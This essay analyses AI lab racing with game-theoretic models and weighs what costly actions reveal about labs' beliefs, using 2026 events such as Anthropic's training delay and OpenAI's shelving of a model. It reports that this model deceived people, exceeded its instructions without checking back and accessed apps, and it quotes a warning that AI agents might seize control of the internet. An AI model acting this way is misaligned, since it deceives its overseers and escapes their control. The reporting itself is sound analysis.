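More safety work doesn't settle the question either. If every lab had to devote 25% of its computing power to safety, racing labs would raise their research share from 50% to 75%. The extra safety work would still cut the risk to 54%, but the labs would use part of the safety gain to move faster.

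### When fear is a reason to hurry

In Gan's model the danger slows labs down to some extent, because each one's own speed adds to it. Tan reaches a bleaker result for two players in a race where the winner takes everything. Let π now be the chance that the AI is safe, V its value if it is, I the cost of deploying it, and D the cost of a catastrophe to each player. A player that deploys first can expect

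πV − (1 − π)D − I,

while one that waits and lets the other deploy can expect −(1 − π)D. The catastrophe term is the same in both, so it cancels. Deploying first is better whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is.

Suppose π = 0.8, V = 50, I = 10 and D = 500. The player that deploys first expects to lose 70, and the player that waits expects to lose 100. Both would prefer that nobody deployed, because then they would lose nothing, but if one of them is going to deploy, each would rather go first. If the catastrophe is ten times worse (D = 5,000), the expected losses rise to 970 and 1,000, and the player that goes first still expects to lose 30 less.

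Fear of catastrophe can even speed a player up if it thinks it is the safer of the two. If it believes its own AI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%, it expects to lose 150 by waiting instead of 100, so the advantage of going first rises from 30 to 80. If the catastrophe is ten times as bad, the advantage rises to 530, so the most frightened lab could be the fastest. Tan calls the extra incentive to go first the "saviour premium" and finds this kind of reasoning in how the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have justified their companies' pace.

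This reasoning assumes that somebody will deploy. Tan contrasts the AI race with a nuclear standoff, where a player that holds back can expect to survive, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. A lab that cites this kind of model therefore needs evidence that its rival would soon deploy a system at least as dangerous as its own.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) studied how people behave in a small race of this kind, analysing the choices of 338 people who were recruited online and put in pairs. Each player played a company and in every round chose Safe, which moved it forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps and also earned more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last. The leader at the end won 100 points.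 But a player who won or tied could lose everything earned in the game, with a probability that grew with the share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and how much risk they took in a separate task did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was imitation. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe roughly doubled after the opponent had chosen it.

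The evidence for the effect in the title is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048) and lost significance (p = 0.113) when the researchers left players' first-round choices out of the analysis. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, being further behind, if anything, lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe again.

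The players knew the rules and could see their own accumulated risk, so choosing Unsafe did not mean they disbelieved the risk. But the experiment does not test Tan's argument, because a reckless player could not harm an opponent, and a player who stayed safe and lost the race kept what they had earned.

### Precautions that would not cost the lead

If a lab would probably race whether or not its leaders feared a catastrophe, seeing it race should barely change a rival's view of whether they do. Suppose the rival starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the leaders fear a catastrophe. If leaders who fear one would race 85% of the time and leaders who don't would race 95% of the time, seeing the lab race lowers the rival's estimate only to about 47%.

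Neglecting a precaution that takes few resources is stronger evidence of disbelief than racing is, because competition doesn't explain it. If a rival starts out 50% confident that a lab's leaders are worried, and worried leaders would take the precaution 90% of the time and unworried ones 40% of the time, finding that the lab hasn't taken it lowers that confidence to 14%. The best precautions to check noticeably reduce the danger, take few resources and don't let a competitor get ahead.

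Williams and Freund name several commitments that Anthropic could have made in February 2026. It could have promised a minimum level of staff or investment for its safety goals, or required its board to approve any model above a certain level of capability. It could also have committed to working with outside reviewers, which would have encouraged reviewing organisations to form. Anthropic partly did this in April, when it gave its oversight trust the power to request outside reviews.

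OpenAI's 20% pledge is a similar case. It covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, so its share of the total would have shrunk as the company grew. Keeping the pledge would have been a much smaller sacrifice than pausing, so breaking it damages OpenAI's credibility more than continuing to train models does. But a company can neglect a precaution because it is badly organised, or because the people who control the budget are less worried than those who made the promise.

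A lab's response to rules that would bind every lab may reveal more about its beliefs than anything else it does. In Gan's model, each lab's expected value is about 3.3 times as high under a common rule as in the race, even after accounting for the risk of catastrophe and the longer wait. A lab that believed the danger was as large as the model assumes should therefore want the rule even if it cared only about its own profits, while a lab that saw little danger would not have that reason to accept years of delay.

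OpenAI's record on this is mixed. Axios reported that it helped shape the language of the July petition for an international framework, and Sam Altman said he had discussed the need to slow development with White House officials. But Bores accused the company of working against mandatory audits in the states. Audits would slow labs much less than Gan's common rule would, so fear of losing the race is a poor reason to oppose them. A lab might still object to a particular bill because the bill was badly drafted or because the lab wanted one national law, and a rival would need to know which alternative it supported.

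### "Others would do it anyway"

Critics can reply that these models give labs too convenient an excuse. If a lab may go ahead whenever somebody else would, it never has to stop, however great the danger. Every lab can point to the others, and countries can do the same. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause, saying that the Chinese wouldn't pause. Anthropic's policy shows how such an excuse can grow. In 2023 the excuse was an exception for an extreme emergency, and in 2026 it was a general reason for not promising to pause.

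The excuse also assumes that one lab's restraint would make no difference, which may be false. In Gan's model, if one of the three labs cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two slow down as well, from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That drop of 18 percentage points is only about a quarter of what the common rule would achieve, but it is still a difference. The claim would be closer to the truth in Tan's model, where a rival's launch carries the same risk as the lab's own.

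Gan's labs race partly because each one ignores the harm its speed does to the others. Several real labs say they exist to benefit humanity, and a lab that gave full weight to everyone else's losses would accept a much longer delay than Gan's labs do. So when a lab that claims this purpose races, critics may be right to doubt something it has said, but its leaders may believe their warnings and care more about winning than they admit.

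If a lab sincerely believes it must keep racing because its rivals will, it should be willing to stop if they did, and it can promise this in advance. Anthropic has adopted some commitments of this kind, which apply when it can be confident that other relevant developers are following the same recommendations. But Anthropic itself decides whether it is confident, so a rival that slowed down first would still have to convince it.

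## Which actions would reveal what a lab privately believes?

A lab that keeps racing may or may not believe its own warnings, so a rival has to look for actions that only a believer would take. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence used the job market to describe the condition for such an action. If studying is easier for able people, a degree can be worth getting for them but not for others, so an employer learns something about ability from the degree even if the course taught nothing useful. For an AI lab, the action must be worth taking if the lab believes the risk is high, but not if it believes the risk is low.

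Suppose a lab that delays its next model loses 15 in sales and competitive position but gains 8 in reputation. The delay also prevents expected losses, which a worried lab values at 40 and an unworried lab at 5. The worried lab gains 40 + 8 − 15 = 33 by delaying. The unworried lab would lose 2, so it releases on schedule, and a rival that sees a delay can conclude that the lab is worried. If the gain in reputation is 20 instead, the unworried lab gains 10 by delaying. Both kinds of lab then delay, so the rival can't tell from the delay whether the lab is worried.

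A bigger sacrifice is not always a better signal. With a reputation gain of 8, a delay distinguishes a worried lab from an unworried one only if it costs between 13 and 48. Below that range both labs delay, and above it neither does, which is one reason the absence of a long one-sided pause is such weak evidence of what a lab believes. The rival also has to know what the delay costs the lab that announces it. If its model was running late anyway, a delay might cost only 3, and an unworried lab would make a net gain of 10 by announcing one.

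The reputational gain from a delay depends on how confident observers are that the lab is worried. Suppose half of all labs are worried, and the gain is 15 if observers are certain that the lab is worried and proportionally less if they are unsure. Unworried labs would gain too little from delaying if they all did it, but enough to make it worthwhile if none did. In equilibrium, half of the unworried labs delay, and observers who see a delay are 67% confident that the lab is worried. If the full gain were 10 or less, observers could be certain, and if it were 20, their confidence would be 50%, the same as before they saw the delay.

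An action that reduces the danger is a better test of what a lab believes than giving up money alone, because the action's value to the lab depends on how large the lab thinks the danger is. A worried lab would have no more reason than an unworried one to burn money in public without making anything safer, unless it cared more about being believed. Both would like their rivals to slow down, the worried lab because it fears a catastrophe and the unworried one because it wants the market.

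### Four ways to pay

Political scientists have worked out several ways to attach a cost to a message, mostly to explain how governments make threats believable. James Fearon described two in 1997, tying hands and sinking costs. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that these differ in when the sender bears the cost and whether the cost depends on keeping its word. He called the other two possible combinations instalment costs and reducible costs. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) applied all four to AI in its 2023 report *Decoding Intentions*.

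| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Effect of keeping its word | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | It pays nothing | A public commitment to test models |
| Sunk costs | Now | None | A large investment in testing facilities |
| Instalment costs | Later, often over years | None | Continuing checks on how data centres use their chips |
| Reducible costs | Now | It recovers some of the cost | Research into models that people can interpret |

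A commitment ties a lab's hands only if breaking it would damage the lab. Anthropic could drop its promise to pause without incurring any fixed penalty. The blog Tech Trenches sums up this history in the title *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. Instalment costs have a related weakness, because a sender can often stop incurring them. Quek therefore suggests backing them with a commitment that would be damaging to break.

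Reducible costs work by making the promised action easier to carry out. Quek compares them to packing your bags before you threaten to move out. Packing takes a little effort, which is wasted unless you leave.

Quek tested the four mechanisms on 1,707 American adults, who read about a country that threatened war over a piece of territory and judged whether it would carry out the threat. The threat had a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. For three of the mechanisms, a cost of 10 made the threat more believable, but a cost of 2 did not. With the fourth, reducible costs, even a cost of 2 made it more believable. The participants were members of the public judging imaginary countries, but the result suggests that a rival may ignore a lab's small sacrifice unless it also prepares the lab to do what it has promised. In an earlier experiment by Quek, people with more resolve were more likely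 to sink costs, so doing so was an informative signal, but it did not make their opponents give way more often.

### The chatbot that Anthropic held back

One CSET case study compared the releases of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's chatbot Claude. OpenAI published GPT-4 with a system card, a document describing the model's risks and the company's precautions. Anthropic held Claude back until another company had released a similar product. CSET considered the delay the more credible signal and classed the revenue Anthropic gave up as an instalment cost. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, CSET also criticised the hype around ChatGPT and the "race to the bottom" on safety that its launch may have set off.

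By Spence's test, Claude's delay is weaker evidence of Anthropic's beliefs than it looks. A rival should judge a sacrifice by what the lab expected to lose, and Anthropic made its decision before ChatGPT's success showed how valuable an early launch could be. As a young company with an unfinished product, it may also have expected to lose little by waiting.

Helen Toner, who co-wrote the report, was then on OpenAI's board. According to a New York Times account relayed by Futurism, Sam Altman reprimanded her in an email, saying the report put the company at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating it. The New Yorker later reported, citing one source, that he had set board members against each other to force her out. Altman was briefly removed from OpenAI that November. Toner had little to gain from publicly ranking a competitor's signals above her own company's, so her opinion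 deserves more weight than if she had praised OpenAI. But Altman's reaction would discourage other insiders from publishing such comparisons.

### Five sacrifices from autumn 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed principles for AI legislation and described several costly steps the company had taken voluntarily "as a demonstration of our belief in these principles" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision.

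Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to make later models more capable, as reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) adds that the company was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. It had also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

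Two months earlier, on 28 September, OpenAI confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and would go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

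| Action | What the lab gives up | Who can check | Explanation that needs no fear of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | Time against rivals | Staff, and outside evaluators working inside the lab | A normal gap between training runs, or a shortage of chips |
| Staff moved to safety | Work on more capable models | Staff and, in part, anyone who follows their careers | Better safeguards help to sell models |
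| 14-day wait | Two weeks of research help from each new model | Staff and evaluators | Good publicity at a modest price |
| Pause in general release | Sales | Customers | Pressure from the government, or fear of lawsuits |
| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | An improved product | Anyone can see that it did not launch | The product was unreliable |

### How much each one reveals

Amodei called the six-week training delay very substantial, because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. But the median estimate from the AI Futures Project's model is that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, partly because Anthropic's other research continued in the meantime. Lifland (2026), who reports this estimate in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks it is slightly too low.

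These claims are compatible, since a company could lose valuable ground while barely postponing the danger. But such a delay would be a poor signal of what the company believes. In the earlier example, the decision to delay distinguished the worried lab from an unworried one because the delay prevented losses that the worried lab valued at 40. A delay that postpones the danger by only two or three days prevents much less, so a worried lab has little more reason to choose it than an unworried one. The signal therefore depends mostly on whether Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights harder to steal and its next model better aligned, and rivals cannot see whether it does.

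The commercial cost is uncertain too. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Investors may have been reacting to something else, such as the weekend's rumours that the company had found a way to defeat encryption. Amodei also could not have been sure beforehand how they would react. But the rise doesn't suggest that the delay hurt the company.

LessWrong readers commenting on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) also debated whether the delay was real. A user called Archimedes suggested that Anthropic might have just finished a round of pretraining and now need its computing power for the later stages. Another user replied that somebody would blow the whistle if the company used such a public statement as cover for racing ahead. A third argued that Anthropic would lose its credibility for a very minor gain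 by faking a pause, unless superintelligence was only months away. That exception matters because a rival most needs to trust a lab's signals just before the most dangerous step.

Anthropic had a motive to improve its reputation whether or not it was worried. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months. A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and shortly afterwards, on the day the company's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters. Because Anthropic recruits people by being known for safety, it could not ignore this criticism for long.

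Amodei describes how he uses that reputation. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice, and he calls this a "Race to the Top". If it works, even unworried labs will adopt the practice to attract recruits. That makes the industry safer, but adopting the practice then reveals less about what a lab believes. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) similarly treats companies' good conduct as a response to signals from workers, governments and campaigners, who can change a company's incentives. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that candidates may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which may lead other companies to overestimate how much recruits care about it.

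The staff transfer is probably better evidence of belief than the training delay. People who can build frontier models are scarce, the company loses their work on new capabilities for as long as the transfer lasts, and safety work is worth more to a lab that expects trouble. The transfer would also be hard to fake, because more than 100 people know whether they have changed jobs. The main doubt is that monitoring and safeguards also have commercial uses, especially for a company that has stopped releasing models until its protections improve. Anthropic could also move people back later without telling anyone.

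The 14-day wait may be a larger sacrifice than the training delay, if Anthropic sticks to it. Lifland estimates that maintaining it throughout the period of fastest progress would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, and competition could explain why Anthropic chose a shorter one. But the company has called the wait an experiment and can end it at any time.

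Withholding a model from general release has the clearest financial cost. Dean W. Ball notes in *35 thoughts on what has happened and what America should do* that labs recoup much of a model's enormous training cost in the few months before competitors catch up. If that period lasts four months, a six-week delay uses up about a third of it. *The Deferral Trap* recounts that Anthropic made this kind of sacrifice in April 2026, when it published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview but gave the model only to selected partners because of its hacking abilities.

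A pause in release shows that a lab fears what customers might do with a model. It is much weaker evidence that the lab fears losing control of the model, because the lab can keep using it internally. A limited release can also reflect outside pressure rather than the lab's own judgment. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI restricted its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of vetted organisations in June 2026 under pressure from the Trump administration, and said this should not become the long-term default.

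Amodei says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue, or much of its commercial lead, for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a real short-term sacrifice and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances force its decision in ways that aren't obvious. A rival trying to infer Anthropic's beliefs would have the most trouble with the forced decisions, because from outside they look the same as voluntary ones.

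OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra is hard to interpret for a different reason. Businesses don't want an AI agent that lies or exceeds its instructions, so an unworried lab might have cancelled the model simply because it was a bad product. In the earlier example, if the unworried lab expected to avoid losses of 12 instead of 5, it would gain 5 by holding the model back. Cancelling also cost OpenAI less than it might seem. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before, so its customers already had something new to buy.

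OpenAI confirmed the decision only after a newspaper had reported it. If the company expected no credit for cancelling, the decision is stronger evidence of concern, because an unworried lab would have had less reason to make it. Without the 8 for reputation, the unworried lab in the example would lose 3 by holding the model back instead of gaining 5. CSET notes in its *Summary of Decoding Intentions* that not all signals are intentional. A rival can often learn more from unintentional ones, unless the company arranged the leak. The episode also shows that a bad result in a safety test can stop a launch at OpenAI, which a competitor may find more useful to know than how frightened the company's leaders are.

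### Bonds, rewards and preparations

Labs could make their promises more expensive to break. A lab that announced a delay could deposit a bond with a neutral party and lose it if an auditor found that training had continued. In the example, an unworried lab that promised a delay and secretly kept training would gain the 8 in reputation without delaying. To make the deception unprofitable, the bond would have to exceed 20 if the auditor caught 40% of such breaches, or 80 if it caught only 10%. An honest lab would get its money back unless the auditor made a mistake.

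The bond would have to be large for a company of Anthropic's size. A $100 million bond would be about 0.1% of the $81 billion that its stock-market listing raised (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

Better detection would allow a smaller bond. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, Brundage proposes rewarding people anywhere in the world who expose false claims of safety, as the American financial regulator does for reports of fraud. If 100 employees knew that a pause was fake, and each independently had a 1% chance of reporting it, there would be a 63% chance that at least one would. A reward that raised each person's chance to 3% would raise the total to 95%. The unilateralist's curse follows the same arithmetic, but here it helps that one person can act alone. False reports also become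 more likely, and Brundage warns that the scheme must not tempt people to spread disinformation or to cause the violations they report. Some employees have already given up their shares in order to speak freely.

He also suggests trial runs of verification. In the Joint Verification Experiment, American and Soviet scientists tested whether each side could detect the other's underground nuclear explosions. AI labs could stop some of their training for a few days and let auditors chosen by their competitors try to confirm that it had stopped. A failed trial would do little harm, and the labs would learn which promises anyone could enforce.

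Quek's reducible costs suggest another signal. A lab that says it would stop if its rivals did could prepare to stop, for instance by writing a detailed plan, warning investors, and signing customer contracts that allow for delays. The lab would then lose less by pausing later, and these steps would be partly wasted if it never intended to pause. Anthropic's staff transfers already have some of this effect, since a lab loses less by pausing when fewer of its people are working on new capabilities.

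A bond of this sort shows that a lab intends to delay, but not how dangerous it thinks its models are. A guarantee can give better evidence of that belief. In 1976 Spence described contracts, such as warranties, whose terms depend on what the buyer later discovers about the product. Suppose a lab promised to pay $10 billion if its AI agents broke into another organisation's systems within a year, and the extra trust this earned was worth $1 billion to it. The lab would expect to gain from the promise only if it put the chance of a break-in below 10%. It could reveal its estimate more precisely by choosing among guarantees of different sizes. But a lab could offer a guarantee against human extinction whatever it believed, because nobody would be left to claim the money.

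### From concern to a probability

A rival can infer from a costly delay only that the lab's concern has passed some threshold. In the first example, delaying costs a lab 15 and earns it 8 in reputation, so it delays if it values the losses prevented at more than 7. That value depends on the chance of a catastrophe, how bad the lab would consider it, and how much of the risk the delay removes.

| How bad the lab considers a catastrophe | Share of the risk that the delay removes | The lab delays if it puts the risk above |
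|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 7% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 70% |

A rival that knew only that the lab had delayed could not tell which of these rows described it. A lab that puts the risk at 1% might delay, while one that puts it at 60% might carry on because it doubts that waiting would help.

One LessWrong commenter says Amodei has repeatedly put the chance of doom at 15% to 25%. The six-week delay is consistent with that estimate, but also with 2%. Amodei's essay also suggests an upper limit on his estimate, since he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. A rival that trusted this promise could infer from Anthropic's continued work that its leaders don't believe safe AI is impossible. But someone who put the risk at 50% could still think safe AI was possible, and there is no penalty for breaking the promise.

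Amodei has said that Anthropic may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Rivals would learn more from an extension than from the original announcement, because the company would be giving up more time after seeing what six weeks of work had achieved. If training starts on schedule, rivals will have to work out whether the company fixed its security or had never planned to start any earlier.

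## Whose judgment counts as the company's?

When Amodei announced Anthropic's training delay, rivals could infer something about his own beliefs, but it is less clear that they learned the company's judgment. A lab employs thousands of people who disagree about the danger, and its official position depends partly on how it combines their views.

### Three bodies and two answers

Suppose three bodies inside a lab each assess a new model. Leadership thinks the model is dangerous but expects the safeguards to work. The safety team thinks the model is dangerous and expects the safeguards to fail. The board expects the safeguards to fail but doesn't think the model is dangerous. All three agree that releasing the model is unsafe only if it is dangerous and its safeguards will fail.

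| | Is the model dangerous? | Will the safeguards fail? | Is release unsafe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Yes | No | No |
| Safety team | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Board | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the three bodies vote on the release, they approve it by two votes to one. If they vote on each of the two reasons and then apply the rule they all accept, they reject it. The majority's views are inconsistent even though each body's own views are consistent.

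Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002) that no procedure can always turn consistent individual views into a complete and consistent group view while giving every member equal weight and treating every question the same way. A group can avoid the dilemma by voting only on the reasons and deducing the conclusion, or by letting one person decide. Companies mostly let one person decide, so a lab can present a consistent position no matter how divided its staff are.

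If each of the three bodies tossed a separate coin to answer each question, this contradiction would arise about 9% of the time. In a large workforce it can be almost certain. If 60% of employees think the model is dangerous, 60% expect the safeguards to fail, and the two opinions are unrelated, only 36% will hold both views and so think the release unsafe.

Real safety arguments have more steps. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), an August 2026 assessment of misaligned models, defends eight main claims, including that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Some of the claims support each other, so the argument may survive if one of them fails. But if the conclusion needed all eight, and three reviewers each rejected two claims with no overlap, a majority would approve every claim even though no reviewer accepted the conclusion.

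Voting on the reasons also tempts people to misstate them. In the example, leadership wants to release the model but would lose a vote on the reasons. It could win by denying that the model is dangerous, since the board already denies it. The minutes would then record that the lab thought the model harmless, when two of its three bodies privately thought it was dangerous. Karnofsky described a similar pressure at Anthropic, where the old promise to pause gave people a reason not to conclude that a model had crossed a threshold.

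A rival could therefore hear several accurate but conflicting accounts of this lab's opinion. Giving exact probabilities would reduce the conflict but not remove it. If each "yes" in the table means 90%, each "no" means 10%, and the two questions are independent, averaging the three bodies' overall estimates gives a 33% chance that release is unsafe. Averaging their probabilities for each question first, then multiplying the two averages, gives 40%.

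### Who decides on paper

Nine companies' safety policies include thresholds for dangerous capabilities, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The companies differ in who judges whether a model has crossed a threshold.

At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards. It assesses the remaining risk and recommends whether the model is safe enough to deploy (OpenAI, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*). Leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision (OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*). The committee can also delay a major release until the company resolves safety concerns (OpenAI, 2025).

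At Anthropic, in-house experts draft the risk report and colleagues criticise it. Under the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision. They approve the report before sending it, along with the internal criticism, to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company.

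Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, and the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended years of talks about giving it more independence. Under the February 2025 version of DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, suitable corporate bodies were to approve its response to a dangerous model. The framework listed three councils as examples, two of DeepMind's and one of Google's, but didn't specify which would make the final decision.

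| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | Technical staff and the Safety Advisory Group | In-house experts | Technical staff |
| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group | Colleagues, and usually outside experts | Not clearly specified |
| Who decides | OpenAI's leadership | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | One or more corporate councils |
| Who else can intervene | The board's committee can delay a release | The board and the Trust must approve in some cases | Presumably Alphabet, as the owner |

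Anthropic needs approval from its board and the Trust when its case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals would create much of the risk anyway. This adds scrutiny to the excuse that racing labs find most convenient. But it could also give executives who want to avoid that scrutiny a reason to conclude that the model is safe in its own right.

Requiring several approvals would make a harmful launch less likely, but it would also block some good ones. In the earlier model of the unilateralist's curse, one judge wrongly approves a harmful launch (V* = −1) 16% of the time. If three judges with independent errors all had to approve, they would pass the harmful launch only 0.4% of the time, but they would pass an equally beneficial one only about 60% of the time. Directors who rely on the executives' information will share many of the executives' errors, so a board's approval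 may add much less than an independent approval would.

The people who assess risk can also change quickly. In May 2026, OpenAI listed its Head of Preparedness among those who could propose changes to its *Frontier Governance Framework*. That August, OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the team's duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). A rival that had learned to trust the team's judgment would have had to start again with those groups.

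Even a lab with one final decision-maker can seem to hold two views. Anthropic has a threshold for when AI doubles the pace of AI progress. On 9 November 2026, it published a system card judging that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met this threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. A day later, it told investors in a filing that it had determined the threshold was met. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both can be true, because the system card covered a single model, while the filing was based on Anthropic's overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A rival that read only one of these documents would have formed a very different view of Anthropic's position depending on which one it read.

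### The board that removed Sam Altman

OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 showed that a board's formal authority may not be enough to make its decisions last. The nonprofit board controlled the whole organisation, and on 17 November four of its six members removed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

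Later evidence points more to distrust between the two sides than to the disagreement about the danger of OpenAI's technology that many outsiders had assumed. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the episode for the company, concluded in March 2024 that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Ilya Sutskever, who was OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the four directors at the time of the decision, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit in October 2025 about a 52-page memo in which he had accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Much of the memo's evidence had come from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer.

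Safety did matter indirectly. Helen Toner, another of the four, said in 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Whatever powers directors have, they can't form a sound judgment of risk if they can't rely on what executives tell them.

The employees' threat is poor evidence of what they thought about risk. They may have made it out of loyalty to Altman or fear that the company would collapse. Many also had money at stake, because investors were about to buy staff shares at an $86 billion valuation.

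OpenAI created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, and Altman sat on it until that September. The attorneys general of California and Delaware later obtained 20 concessions before they let the company restructure. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) considers the most important to be the requirement that directors consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits everyone when they decide safety and security issues. Outsiders cannot yet tell whether directors would win a second confrontation with a popular chief executive.

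### What 1,134 signatures reveal

Employees can also tell outsiders what they think without going through the board. On 28 July 2026, staff at the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition for an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development. It had 1,134 signatures at launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and 1,224 by the next day (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). The total later passed 1,300.

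A copy of *Pacing the Frontier* made on the first day lists 533 signers from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The signers included Amodei and several of his co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, Meta's chief scientist, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. No comparable group from xAI, which was by then part of SpaceX, signed it.

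Andrew Trask, whom thezvi quotes, compared slightly later counts of signers with each company's number of employees on LinkedIn. About 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, against 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. Anthropic's employees may have been more worried, but they could also see their chief executive's name near the top of the list. Although the statement was mild, 267 of the first 1,134 signers stayed anonymous.

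The request was deliberately modest. Signers asked for the ability to slow down later, without having to say that anyone should slow down now. Dean Ball of OpenAI said he did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, while his colleague Leo Gao described a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" that the world had to slow in order to survive. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, complained that the wording played down the risk of extinction. A stronger text would have revealed more about each signer's beliefs but would probably have attracted fewer signatures.

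### The people who leave

Jacob Coxon also signed the statement, and about six weeks later he resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that staff at OpenAI, where he had worked before, had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He thought people at Anthropic understood the stakes but were locked in a race to get there first.

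Amodei did not publicly contradict him about the danger. Within days, according to ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), Amodei warned that AI agents acting together could be capable of seizing control of the internet within six to twelve months if companies did not spend more time on safeguards. The two men seem to have disagreed mainly about whether someone worried about the danger should keep building AI. A rival that saw only their risk estimates might not have predicted which of them would resign.

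Coxon also gave up money. According to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), he left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. This weakens the suspicion that he was trying to raise the company's value, though he still held shares in OpenAI. By Spence's test, the sacrifice would indicate how large he thinks the risk is only if it were easier for someone who believes in the danger. An employee who puts the chance of extinction within a decade at 10% should value shares they plan to sell after that decade only about 10% less than a colleague who sees no danger. That difference is too small to explain a resignation, so giving up the shares is probably better evidence of Coxon's conscience and sense of urgency than of how likely he thinks extinction is.

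He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would lead it to cut corners in the future.

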